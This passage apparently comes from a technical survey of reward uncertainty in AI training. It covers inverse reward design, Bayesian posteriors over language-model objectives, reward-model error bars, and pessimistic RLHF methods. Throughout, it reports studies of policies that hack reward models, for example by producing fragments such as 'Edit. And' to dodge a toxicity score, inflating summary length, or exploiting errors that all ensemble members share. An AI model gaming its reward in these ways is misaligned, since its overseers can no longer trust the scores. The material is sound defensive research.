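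Units matter when the robot averages over several rewards, though not when there is only one. If the designer had written R2 in units three times as large, shredding would average 3 and boxing 4.8, and the robot would choose the box. Unless the data fix the scale, the prior determines how much each candidate reward influences the choice.

The proof fails if the agent can still learn, because its actions can then depend on which reward is right. If the owner would answer a question and there were no penalty for asking, the robot could shred under R1 and box under R2, for an average of 9.4. The proof also fails if the agent does something other than maximise the average, such as preparing for the worst candidate. If the agent maximises the average and can't learn more about the reward, its uncertainty makes no difference to what it does.

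Cautious policies don't always do much better than policies that maximise the average return. Bajgar and colleagues compared the two, defining a cautious policy as one that maximises the average over the worst tenth of the posterior. They scored random behaviour as 0 and optimal behaviour as 100. With a near-exact sampled posterior, the cautious policy scored 75.8 under the true reward and the averaging policy scored 75.4. In the worst tenth of cases, they scored 62.1 and 59.9. With QVIRL's posterior, caution lowered the score under the true reward from 70.8 to 66.9. Caution helped far more with AVRIL's overconfident posterior, raising the score from −22, which is worse than random, to 37.

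### Treating a written reward as evidence

A handwritten reward can be ambiguous too. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an imaginary engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks about lava, and the maps she tests the robot on contain none. If the robot later encounters lava, her reward function will still return a number for it, but the number won't reflect anything she wants.

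"Inverse Reward Design" proposes that a robot treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. The designer probably wrote a reward that works well in the environment she had in mind, so the robot should infer which intended rewards would have led her to write it for that environment.

They describe a route ξ by its feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of grass squares it crosses. A reward is a list of weights w, one per feature, and a route scores w·φ(ξ), each count times its weight, added up. Let w̃ be the written weights, w* the intended ones and M̃ the training environment. The likelihood is

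P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃),

where φ̃ is the average feature count of the routes that a robot following w̃ would take in M̃. A written reward is therefore more probable if it leads to behaviour in training that the designer really wants. The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. By Bayes' rule,

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*·φ̃) / Z(w*).

Z(w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written. Without it, an intention that gives every route a high score would seem well supported, even though it would give her no reason to choose one reward over another. Calculating Z(w*) exactly would mean solving a planning problem for each possible reward, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues either use a sample of rewards or pretend that Alice gave β demonstrations of the behaviour her reward produces in training, and then run ordinary IRL.

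No training route crosses lava, so its count in φ̃ is zero, and the likelihood doesn't depend on the weight on lava. Alice's tests therefore support a reward that punishes lava severely just as much as one that ignores it, and only the prior can separate the two. The posterior is wide for features like lava, which her tests gave no information about.

A wide posterior over rewards is useless to a robot that maximises average reward. If the prior treats positive and negative weights alike, the weight on lava averages to zero and the robot drives through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this, so their planner samples a set of weights from the posterior and picks the route with the best worst-case score. In early trials, taking the worst case separately for each step was much more robust than taking it once for the whole route. They suggest this is because the step-by-step version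 needs only one sample per terrain that penalises it, whereas the whole-route version needs a single sample that gets every terrain right.

A worst-case planner also needs a reference point. Adding a constant to every action's value under one reward leaves that reward's preferences unchanged, but it can change which action has the best worst case. The robot at the desk shows how:

| Action | R1, R2 (switching off = 0) | Worst | R1, R2 (shredding = 0) | Worst |
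|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred | 10, −20 | −20 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Box | 4, 4 | 4 | −6, 24 | −6 |
| Switch off | 0, 0 | 0 | −10, 20 | −10 |

The cautious choice depends on the reference point the robot compares its options with. It is the box if the reference point is switching off, and to shred if the reference point is shredding. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points and got the best results from the average behaviour in training, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done there. They expect the best reference point to vary from case to case.

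The main experiment used grid maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass for training and maps with 5% lava for testing, and measured how often the robot entered a lava square. In one version, the robot had a separate feature for lava. In another, two sensors gave matching readings for every terrain during training, but at test time one sensor's reading for lava matched the target and the other's matched grass. In two harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements instead of the terrain type. The simulated designer set the reward directly on those measurements in one of these versions, and on the output of a classifier that could identify only dirt, grass and target in the other.

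Robots that took the written reward literally often drove into lava. Those that used inverse reward design avoided it reliably in the simple versions, and almost as reliably when the reward was defined on the raw measurements. The classifier version was much harder for every method, partly because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

The robot avoids lava without learning what Alice thinks of it. It acts acceptably because it stays close to what she tested, so it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold just as carefully. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list further limits. The method has to solve planning problems during inference, and it represents rewards as simple weighted sums, so it fails if no such sum comes close to the true reward. The designers were simulated, and the error model leaves out systematic mistakes. If Alice had tested the robot on maps with lava and misjudged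 the result, the posterior would put high probability on the wrong rewards.

### Posteriors over the objectives of language models

Researchers have recently applied the same mathematics to trained language models to work out what the models are in effect optimising. Language models are good test cases because researchers can train them on a known reward and check whether the method recovers it.

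Early attempts each produced a single reward. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, recovered rewards from small models trained to avoid toxic language and reported up to 85% accuracy in predicting human preferences. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reached a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true reward. They accept that other rewards could produce the same model and aim only for a reward that explains how training changed the model's behaviour.

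In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) infer a posterior distribution over rewards. They trained language models to lower their toxicity scores from a classifier, then paired each detoxified model's responses with the original model's responses to the same prompts. Their method treats the detoxified response as the preferred one and fits a Bradley-Terry model to the pairs. The reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the language model's representation of a text, with a normal prior on the weights.

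The average recovered reward ranked the detoxified response higher in 75% of pairs for a model with about a billion parameters and in 77% for one with eight billion. On a separate helpfulness task, the figure was 73% for both models. To reduce the ambiguity, Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used each round's posterior as the next round's prior. Compared with a single round, this lowered the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which measures the posterior's volume on a log scale, from −196 to −897, while accuracy changed little, from 76% to 75%.

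The fall is large because it is a total over all the weights. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in the smaller model's internal representation, the typical standard deviation fell only from about 0.95 to 0.80, and many different rewards would still be plausible. A narrower posterior is also not necessarily more accurate.

Bou and colleagues also used the posterior's average to retrain the original model. With the average from the first round of data, the model hacked the reward by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", which avoided toxic words. With the averages from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and toxicity fell about as much as under the true reward. Training on the average discards the posterior's spread, so the improvement came from a better average.

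The variance of the reward helped detect unfamiliar text. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant marker words into some prompts and tested how well different signals identified the affected responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the variance scored 0.86 to 0.88, the average reward 0.63 to 0.71, and the toxicity classifier below 0.6. The variance also correlated strongly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data. This is nearly automatic when the reward is a weighted sum of features, because unusual features multiply the uncertainty in their weights. High variance is therefore a sign that a text is unlike the training data, but the reward can still be wrong when the variance is low.

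Other language-model work may inherit AVRIL's overconfidence. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) builds its training method on AVRIL, whose intervals were far too narrow in Bajgar and colleagues' grid worlds. It would take a separate test to find out whether the same happens with language models.

Inference is easier over a much smaller set of candidate rewards. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI what a speaker would say about something like a friend's bad cake. They assumed that a speaker balances three goals: being informative, being kind, and appearing to have a particular mix of those two aims. Starting from a uniform prior, they sampled from the posterior over five parameters, including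 the weights on the three goals. The fitted values predicted held-out answers with half the squared error of random values.

The inferred weights moved in sensible directions. Instructions to be informative raised the weight on information, and models that did a little step-by-step reasoning projected a more informative balance than models that did none. When Murthy and colleagues followed open models through preference training, the inferred weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. The posterior is manageable because they fixed the possible goals in advance, using a theory of how people speak. They caution that these may not be the goals that best describe a language model, and the method can't detect a goal that the theory leaves out.

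## How well do reward models measure their own uncertainty?

A language reward model can have billions of parameters, far too many for the sampling methods that work on grid worlds. Researchers instead estimate an approximate error bar for each score. Ideally, the bar is wider for responses that are less like the training data.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes the common methods in one notation. For a prompt x and a response y, the model produces a score r(x, y) and an uncertainty u(x, y). The true reward should lie between r − βu and r + βu, where the designer chooses β to set the width of the interval.

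### Four ways to attach an error bar

All four methods start with a pre-trained language model, which turns the prompt and response into an embedding z, a list of numbers that summarises them. An ordinary reward model multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get the reward, r = θ·z.

An ensemble of small heads leaves the language model fixed and trains K small networks on its embeddings, each from a different random start. RewardUQ used 20. The score is their mean and the uncertainty is their standard deviation:

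r = (1/K) Σ rₖ and u = √[Σ (rₖ − r)² / (K − 1)].

The heads tend to agree where the training comparisons constrain them and can differ elsewhere. A penalty for moving far from their starting points helps keep them different.

An ensemble of low-rank adapters changes the language model itself. Each adapter is a small set of extra weights inside the model's layers, so eight adapters require far fewer weights than eight full copies of the model. The mean and standard deviation work as before.

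Dropout sampling needs only one trained network. It sets a random selection of the numbers in z to zero, calculates the score, and repeats this with other selections. RewardUQ applied it to a language model π trained directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The score is then

r(x, y) = λ log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt,

where π₀ is the model before that training and λ is a constant. A response scores highly if the training made it more likely.

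A Bayesian last layer keeps a single set of weights θ but calculates an approximate posterior over them. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and the posterior is another bell curve centred on the best-fitting weights. Its spread comes from the matrix

H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI,

where the sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ here is the strength of the prior. The variance of a score is u² = zᵀH⁻¹z.

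Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for tidiness and one for paper. The robot's owner compares 99 pairs of kitchen clips that differ by 1 in tidiness and not at all in paper. With λ at 1, the diagonal entries of H are 100 for tidiness and 1 for paper. A clip with one unit of tidiness then gets an uncertainty of √(1/100) = 0.1, and a clip with one unit of paper gets 1. Comparing more such pairs would not lower the uncertainty for paper.

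Swapping z⁺ and z⁻ leaves H unchanged, so this uncertainty depends on which responses people compared, not on which they chose. The full formula gives more weight to close comparisons, but RewardUQ omits those weights to save computation.

### Why the scores need centring

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that comparisons between responses to a prompt x determine only the differences between their scores. Each member of an ensemble can therefore add its own constant C(x) to the score of every response to that prompt.

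Suppose one ensemble member scores two responses 5 and 3, and another scores them 1 and −1. Both predict the same 88% chance of the first response being preferred. Yet the standard deviation of each response's score is 2.8, and the second member's score is the lower one for both responses.

Adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to [r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻)]², pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. Both members would then score the responses close to 1 and −1, and the false disagreement would mostly disappear. RewardUQ uses the same penalty and warns that practitioners often overlook it.

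### Too little data, or raters who disagree

Epistemic uncertainty has to be separated from disagreement among people. Suppose an ensemble gives one response a 50% chance of beating another. If every member predicts 50%, the members agree that the choice is a toss-up. If half of them predict 10% and half predict 90%, more comparisons might settle the question. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 in both cases, but it divides differently:

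total variance = variance between the members' predictions + average variance within each prediction.

The toss-up gives 0 + 0.25 and the split ensemble gives 0.16 + 0.09. Only the variance between members is epistemic.

All four methods assume that everyone's choices reflect one true reward function and that any disagreement is noise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what happens when this assumption is false. It uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or what instructions they received.

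In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Suppose that information about a grant for poorer students is worth −1 to the 80% of users who are well off and +20 to the other 20%. Its average value is 3.2, but 80% of raters prefer responses without it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. The researchers prove that the Bradley-Terry method ranks responses by their average chance of beating the alternatives, a voting rule called the Borda count, and that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value.

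Their alternative gives each response a distribution of scores. In the mean-variance version, response a has a mean μₐ and a spread σₐ, and

P(a preferred to b) = Φ[(μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below t. If the means differ by 2, a wins 92% of the time when both spreads are 1 but only 68% when both are 3. A categorical version assigns a probability to each of several evenly spaced scores, so it can represent two opposed camps.

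Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a mean-variance model and a categorical model on a dataset in which half the comparisons rewarded helpfulness and half rewarded harmlessness, with no labels to show which was which. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that the text explains. For the mean-variance model, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the mixture, so the model had detected the conflict. Judging responses by the bottom 1% of the categorical model's score distribution reduced how often harmful answers were preferred on jailbreak prompts from 32% to 13%.

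Even with unlimited comparisons, these spreads would stay wide wherever people disagree, whereas an ensemble's spread should shrink. An agent therefore can't tell from σ alone whether more evidence would help. The spread is also the output of a single network, which may be wrong about unfamiliar text.

### How to grade an error bar

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins, measures the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighting each by bin size. If a bin holds 100 responses that the model gave an 80% chance of winning, and 70 of them win, the gap for that bin is 0.10.

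A reward model can have low ECE without distinguishing better responses from worse ones. For example, a model that gave every response a 50% chance of being preferred would be perfectly calibrated on pairs presented in both orders. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, also penalises uninformative predictions. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) recommends training on the Brier score with labels that record how confident the rater was, because standard training gives a 51% preference and a 99% preference the same label.

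RewardUQ extends ECE to the error bars by checking whether actual frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. Very wide bounds pass automatically, so it adds a ranking score. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. If w is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, T the share it ranks correctly with confidence, and F the share it ranks wrongly with confidence, the score is

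T / [w + 0.2(1 − w)] − F / [(1 − w) + 0.2w].

A model would score 0.365 if it ranked 80% of pairs correctly and was confident about half of its correct rankings and a fifth of its wrong ones. If its intervals shrank to zero width, it would be confident about every ranking and score 0.397. A higher ranking score therefore doesn't always mean more useful intervals, and RewardUQ acknowledges that the score involves trade-offs.

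### What RewardUQ found

The researchers started from general-purpose Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and from Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, which their developers had already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Tests of adapters and dropout stopped at 4 billion parameters because those methods take more computation. The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and Tulu 3 (273,000). The test set was RewardBench, which covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

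The Bayesian last layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback. The language model's size and earlier training mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model fixed did much better with a Skywork reward model than with a general-purpose model, where they fell behind adapters and dropout, which can adjust the embeddings. Most earlier studies used general-purpose models, so starting from a reward model could probably have improved their estimates.

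Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence. Calibration was otherwise similar across methods. Expected calibration error was usually below 0.10 and the error of the bounds below 0.04, though the error of the bounds rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the 32-billion-parameter model.

### Mistakes that every member shares

These figures measure something different from the weaker-looking result that Gleave and Irving (2022) reported four years earlier in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single language model to judge summaries. The ensembles' overall probabilities were also well calibrated, but their error bars were a poor guide to which judgments were wrong.

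One study tested whether the variance among an ensemble's predictions tracks the ensemble's error. It trained one model on all the human data and treated that model's probabilities as the truth, then trained ensembles on labels drawn from those probabilities. The rank correlation between variance and actual error was 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. Using the variance to choose which comparisons to label was no better than choosing at random.

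RewardUQ's tests could miss this weakness. Even if every response had an error bar of the same width, the error bars would look informative, because they don't overlap when two responses' scores are far apart, and a model usually ranks such pairs correctly.

Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they came from the same pre-trained model. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this by pre-training five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 resulting reward models had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when one of them picked the best of several responses, reward models from other pre-training runs scored its choice much lower than those from the same run did. Ensembles that share a pre-trained model therefore understate the uncertainty.

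In an ensemble of reward models, each member's score is the true reward plus an error shared by all members and an individual error. The standard deviation between members depends only on the individual errors. If every member overrates a response by exactly 3 points, the ensemble's score is 3 points too high, but its measured uncertainty is zero. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that larger ensembles converge on the true reward if the members' errors average out, and otherwise on the true reward plus the shared error. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) adds that a search for high-scoring responses can exploit the shared error.

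This is a particular concern for a small layer on top of a fixed reward model, the set-up that did best in RewardUQ. Any mistake the Skywork models learned from their 26 million comparisons is already in the embedding, but the error bar measures only the uncertainty in the last layer.

### Process reward models on harder problems

A process reward model estimates, at each step of a solution, the probability that the final answer will be correct. Researchers can check this estimate by having a language model finish the solution many times, which makes calibration much easier to test than for preferences.

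*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) found that process reward models overestimate the chance of success when a weaker language model solves the problems. In *Distributional Process Reward Models*, Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026) trained a correction on MATH benchmark problems and tested it on AIME, a harder competition. The table gives one process reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) before and after correction for three solvers.

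| Solver | MATH500 | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.44 → 0.08 | 0.57 → 0.09 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.17 → 0.03 | 0.56 → 0.30 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.19 → 0.03 | 0.77 → 0.42 |

The correction reduced the error in every case, but for the two stronger solvers, the corrected error on AIME was still larger than the uncorrected error on MATH500. Llama is an easy case because it almost never solves an AIME problem. The MATH500 results look somewhat better than they should because they include problems used to train the correction.

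*Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the error into a part from imperfect learning and a part from a change of solver. Suppose the model predicts an 80% chance of success, the solver that generated its training data succeeds 70% of the time, and the solver now in use succeeds 30% of the time. Of the total error of 50 percentage points, 10 come from imperfect learning and 40 from the change of solver. An ensemble may reveal the 10 points, but there is no reason to expect it to reveal the 40, because every member learned from the same solver's results.

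One ensemble method gives more weight to the members that best explain held-out data, then shifts weight towards members that give lower scores. On four tests of reasoning about images, it cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.257 to 0.186. The shift corrects for a known tendency to overestimate, but it doesn't detect which particular scores are wrong.

### Outputs that a policy has been optimised to produce

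Benchmark responses come from a fixed collection, whereas a policy in training searches for responses that score highly. Giving the top score to one bad response in 1,000 would barely affect a reward model's ECE. But a policy that generates 1,000 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one has a 63% chance of generating at least one of these bad responses.

RewardUQ did not train policies, so that it could assess the quality of the uncertainty estimates separately from the effects of the training algorithm. This makes for a cleaner comparison between methods, but leaves open whether their error bars would stay reliable when a policy is optimised against the reward model. There is reason to doubt this, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models agreed less and less about a policy's outputs as training went on.

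In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) measured a reward model's calibration during policy training. Both work for FuturixAI, which built the reward model, a 27-billion-parameter language model adapted to give the probability that an answer is correct. They calibrated it on 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, then froze it and used it to train a small policy on mathematics problems. Over 25,600 of the policy's answers, the reward model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model in the ordinary way. The reward model's average score stayed slightly below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so the policy hadn't learned to inflate its scores.

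The result was worse when training used only problems the policy usually failed. The average predicted probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers the reward model accepted stayed at 9–10%, which suggests that the harder problems, rather than reward hacking, caused the overconfidence. Both runs were short, at 100 and 50 training steps, so they are weak evidence of what heavier optimisation would do.

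Agnihotri and Kapoor propose recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems. An answer key can supply the labels in mathematics. For a reward model fitted to human preferences, people would have to judge the policy's latest outputs, and repeat this as the policy changed.

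## Does penalising uncertainty stop reward hacking?

An uncertainty estimate affects the policy only if training uses it. Under pessimism, the policy trains on a score that falls as uncertainty rises, so it gains less from responses that the reward model can't score reliably. This prevents much of the reward hacking that exploits mistakes specific to one reward model, but does little about mistakes that all the reward models share.

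### How a small error becomes a large one

Developers optimise a language model's responses against a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), training makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀. It maximises

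average reward − β × KL(π, π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] over the policy's own responses. The best policy under this objective is

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

If the reward model overrates a bad response by 3 points and β is 1, the policy's odds of giving that response rather than a correctly scored one rise by a factor of e³, or about 20. If β is 0.5, the factor is about 400. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* derives the resulting loss of true reward, which also depends exponentially on the error divided by β.

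A large β limits the damage, but it also limits how far the policy can move towards good responses that the reward model scores accurately. Staying close to π₀ does not guarantee safety either. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers a dataset that covers the best option well but includes a poor option in only one comparison. If the best option is truly 1 point better, the poor one still wins that comparison 27% of the time. The paper constructs cases of this kind in which several methods that train directly on comparisons have a chance of about 10% or more of ending up at least 0.15 below the best available policy, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. This can happen even when the policy has barely moved from π₀.

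### Three rules and one formula

Ensembles offer a more selective kind of caution, because the members' disagreement shows where to apply it. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the members' scores R₁, …, R_K into one:

- the mean, μ;
- the minimum, the lowest score that any member gives;
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance, μ − λσ².

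They presented the rules as separate options. In 2026, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* derived all three from a single formula,

r̃ = −β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E averages over the members. The derivation imagines an adversary who can shift probability towards the members with low scores, but pays β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the original ones. The adversary's best choice multiplies each member's probability by exp(−r/β), up to a constant, and r̃ is the resulting average score plus the adversary's payment.

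Suppose eight members of an ensemble score an answer +5 and two score it −5. The mean is 3, the minimum is −5 and the variance is 16. With β at 4, the adversary raises the probability of −5 from 20% to 75%, which lowers the average score to −2.5. Adding the adversary's penalty of 2.8 for changing the probabilities gives an r̃ of about 0.3.

| Rule | β = 4 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 | 3 |
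| Minimum | −5 | −5 |
| Exact formula | 0.3 | −4.2 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 1 | −13 |

If every member gave a rival answer 2 points, the mean would favour the disputed answer and the other rules would favour the rival.

The exact formula approaches the mean score as β grows, because the adversary is more constrained, and the minimum as β shrinks towards zero. The variance rule, with λ = 1/(2β), matches the exact formula when the scores follow a bell curve. Here the scores form two clusters, and at β = 0.5 the rule gives −13, although no member scores the answer below −5. *A Unifying Lens* still recommends the variance rule for small ensembles, because the finer details of a distribution are hard to estimate from a few members. With five members, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

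For simplicity, *A Unifying Lens* uses the same β in this formula as in the policy's objective, but a designer could choose a different β here to set a different level of caution.

Probability theory alone does not require pessimism. The same paper shows that averaging over the uncertain reward in another standard derivation of the policy gives β log E[exp(r/β)], which raises the scores of uncertain answers. At β = 4, the disputed answer would score 4.2, which is above its mean. Designers add pessimism because optimisation pushes the policy towards the reward model's mistakes, and a high score is more likely to be a mistake when the ensemble members disagree about it.

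### The first experiments

Coste and colleagues used a set-up from earlier work by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people. Because the gold model can score any response, researchers can see when the policy starts to exploit the smaller reward models it trains against.

The gold model had 7 billion parameters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 instructions. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained ensembles of five small reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed.

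Compared with single reward models, ensembles of 44-million-parameter models raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones in best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses. With noisy labels, using the ensemble's mean score eventually led to overoptimisation, in which the gold score falls while the learned score keeps rising, but using the minimum or the variance rule did not.

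Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two pessimistic rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty of 0.01, which barely reduced performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large and performed much worse. With noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy trained on the mean, but rose by only 20% under the variance rule. This suggests that training on the mean pushed the policy towards responses that some members overrated.

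Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion later that year, using human preferences for two of their three tasks. They compared ensembles of reward models from different pre-training runs with ensembles whose members shared a run. In best-of-n sampling on Reddit posts, summaries beat the starting model's 90% of the time with different pre-training runs, 87.3% with a shared run and 85.3% with a single reward model. These figures are for the mean rule and the largest reward models in the ensembles, which had 3 billion parameters. A larger reward model judged the summaries.

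Using ensemble members from different pre-training runs helped because their errors overlapped less, so more of them cancelled out. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less than the choice of members. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the minimum was worse overall than the alternatives. *A Unifying Lens* explains that the minimum discards every score but one, which is wasteful when the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors.

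In reinforcement learning, the judge's score sometimes fell while the training score rose. This happened most with single reward models, often with ensembles that shared their pre-training, and rarely with the more diverse ensembles. A second judge, the language model PaLM 2, detected more hacking than the first, which was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. An evaluator trained on the same data as the reward models can therefore miss the same faults.

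### The hacks that survived

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the policy had learned from even the most diverse ensembles.

| Task | What the policy learned to do |
|---|---|
| Helpful dialogue | Put about half of its responses in list form, compared with about 8% in the human data |
| Summarising Reddit posts | Write summaries twice as long, with copied passages twice as long |
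| Summarising news without factual errors | Write shorter summaries that leave out numbers |

The ensembles' members largely agreed that these changes were improvements, so measuring their disagreement did not reveal the problem. Members tend to disagree when options near their training data are almost equally good. Far from the data, they may all extrapolate in the same direction, and optimisation pushes the policy into those regions.

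The hacks also had different origins. People slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, so the reward models learned a real preference and the policy took it to extremes. Lists were about equally common in preferred and rejected responses, so the comparisons gave no obvious reason to favour them. Yet with three of the five members, each used alone, the policy also came to use lists in about half of its responses.

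### Training the reward model to be pessimistic

An ensemble can be cautious only where its members happen to disagree. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, instead retrain a single reward model to give low scores wherever the data allow it. Each round of their method, PET, works as follows:

1. A language model writes 64 responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks its favourite.
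2. Training lowers the favourite's score relative to a response from a reference policy.
3. A second term in the training loss penalises the reward model for predicting the human comparisons badly.

In symbols, PET looks for the reward r that minimises

[V(π_r, r) − V(π_ref, r)] + c × L(r),

where π_r is best-of-n sampling with r, π_ref is the reference policy, V is the average score under r, L is the prediction loss on the comparisons and c is a weight. If the comparisons support a high score, lowering it makes the predictions worse, so the score stays high. If they leave the score open, it falls. Among rewards that fit the comparisons about equally well, PET therefore favours the one that gives the least credit to the responses a policy would exploit.

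Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward does nearly as well as any best-of-n policy that the data cover. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The data cover a policy if any reward that predicts the comparisons accurately can't be far wrong about that policy's responses. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward.

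PET was tested on summarising Reddit posts, using models of about a billion parameters. The measure of success was how often a larger language model judged the policy's summary to be better than a human's.

| Reward model | PPO with KL penalty | PPO without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe hacking and the pessimistic one (PET) did not. But PET's best result was only 0.6 points above the best result with an ordinary reward model, so on this task PET mostly replaced the KL penalty. PET had a clearer advantage in writing positive film reviews, where its policy scored 98.3%, compared with 91.8% for ordinary PPO with a KL penalty and 95.0% for the best alternative. The same model labelled the training data and scored the reviews.

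Another approach penalises responses whose internal representations in the reward model are unusual. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) shows that this, too, is a form of pessimism. Let h be the reward model's internal representation of a response, and let Σ be the covariance of h over responses from the starting model. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and its weights differ from the learned ones by a limited amount, the worst-case reward is the learned score minus a penalty proportional to √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h). The penalty is large when h points in a direction that is rare among the starting model's responses. It doesn't depend on disagreement between reward models, so it could catch a hack that every model in an ensemble scores highly, provided the hack's representation is unusual.

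Penalising uncertainty does harm when the unfamiliar response is the better one. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a good response that appears in few comparisons and loses by chance, so training removes something the starting model did well. Lowering the scores of rarely compared responses can't fix this. Their method gradually adjusts the labels of untrustworthy comparisons until those comparisons stop influencing training. Combined with a pessimistic objective, it beat direct preference optimisation, a standard method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, by up to 13 points on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0.

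*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that train first on a fixed dataset and then on their own new responses. Caution in the first stage, in the form of keeping the model closer to its starting point, can increase reward hacking in the second, when the model produces responses unlike those the reward models learned from.

### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides by the uncertainty instead of subtracting it. An action's score is

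μ / [1 + λ(aσₘ + bσₕ)],

where μ is an ensemble's mean estimate of the action's value, σₘ is the spread of those estimates, σₕ is the disagreement among human annotators, and λ, a and b set the strength of the discount.

The main test was a 10 × 10 grid containing three traps, which gave the agent points but counted against it under the true reward. Over the last 100 episodes, a standard deep reinforcement-learning agent entered the traps about 4,290 times and Singha's agent entered them 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. Three algorithms that are cautious in other ways, such as limiting how much the policy changes at each update, did no better than the standard agent.

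In another grid test, Singha switched off parts of the method. Measuring both kinds of uncertainty without discounting the reward reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5. Discounting by annotator disagreement alone reduced them to 9, by the ensemble's spread alone to 4, and by both to nearly zero.

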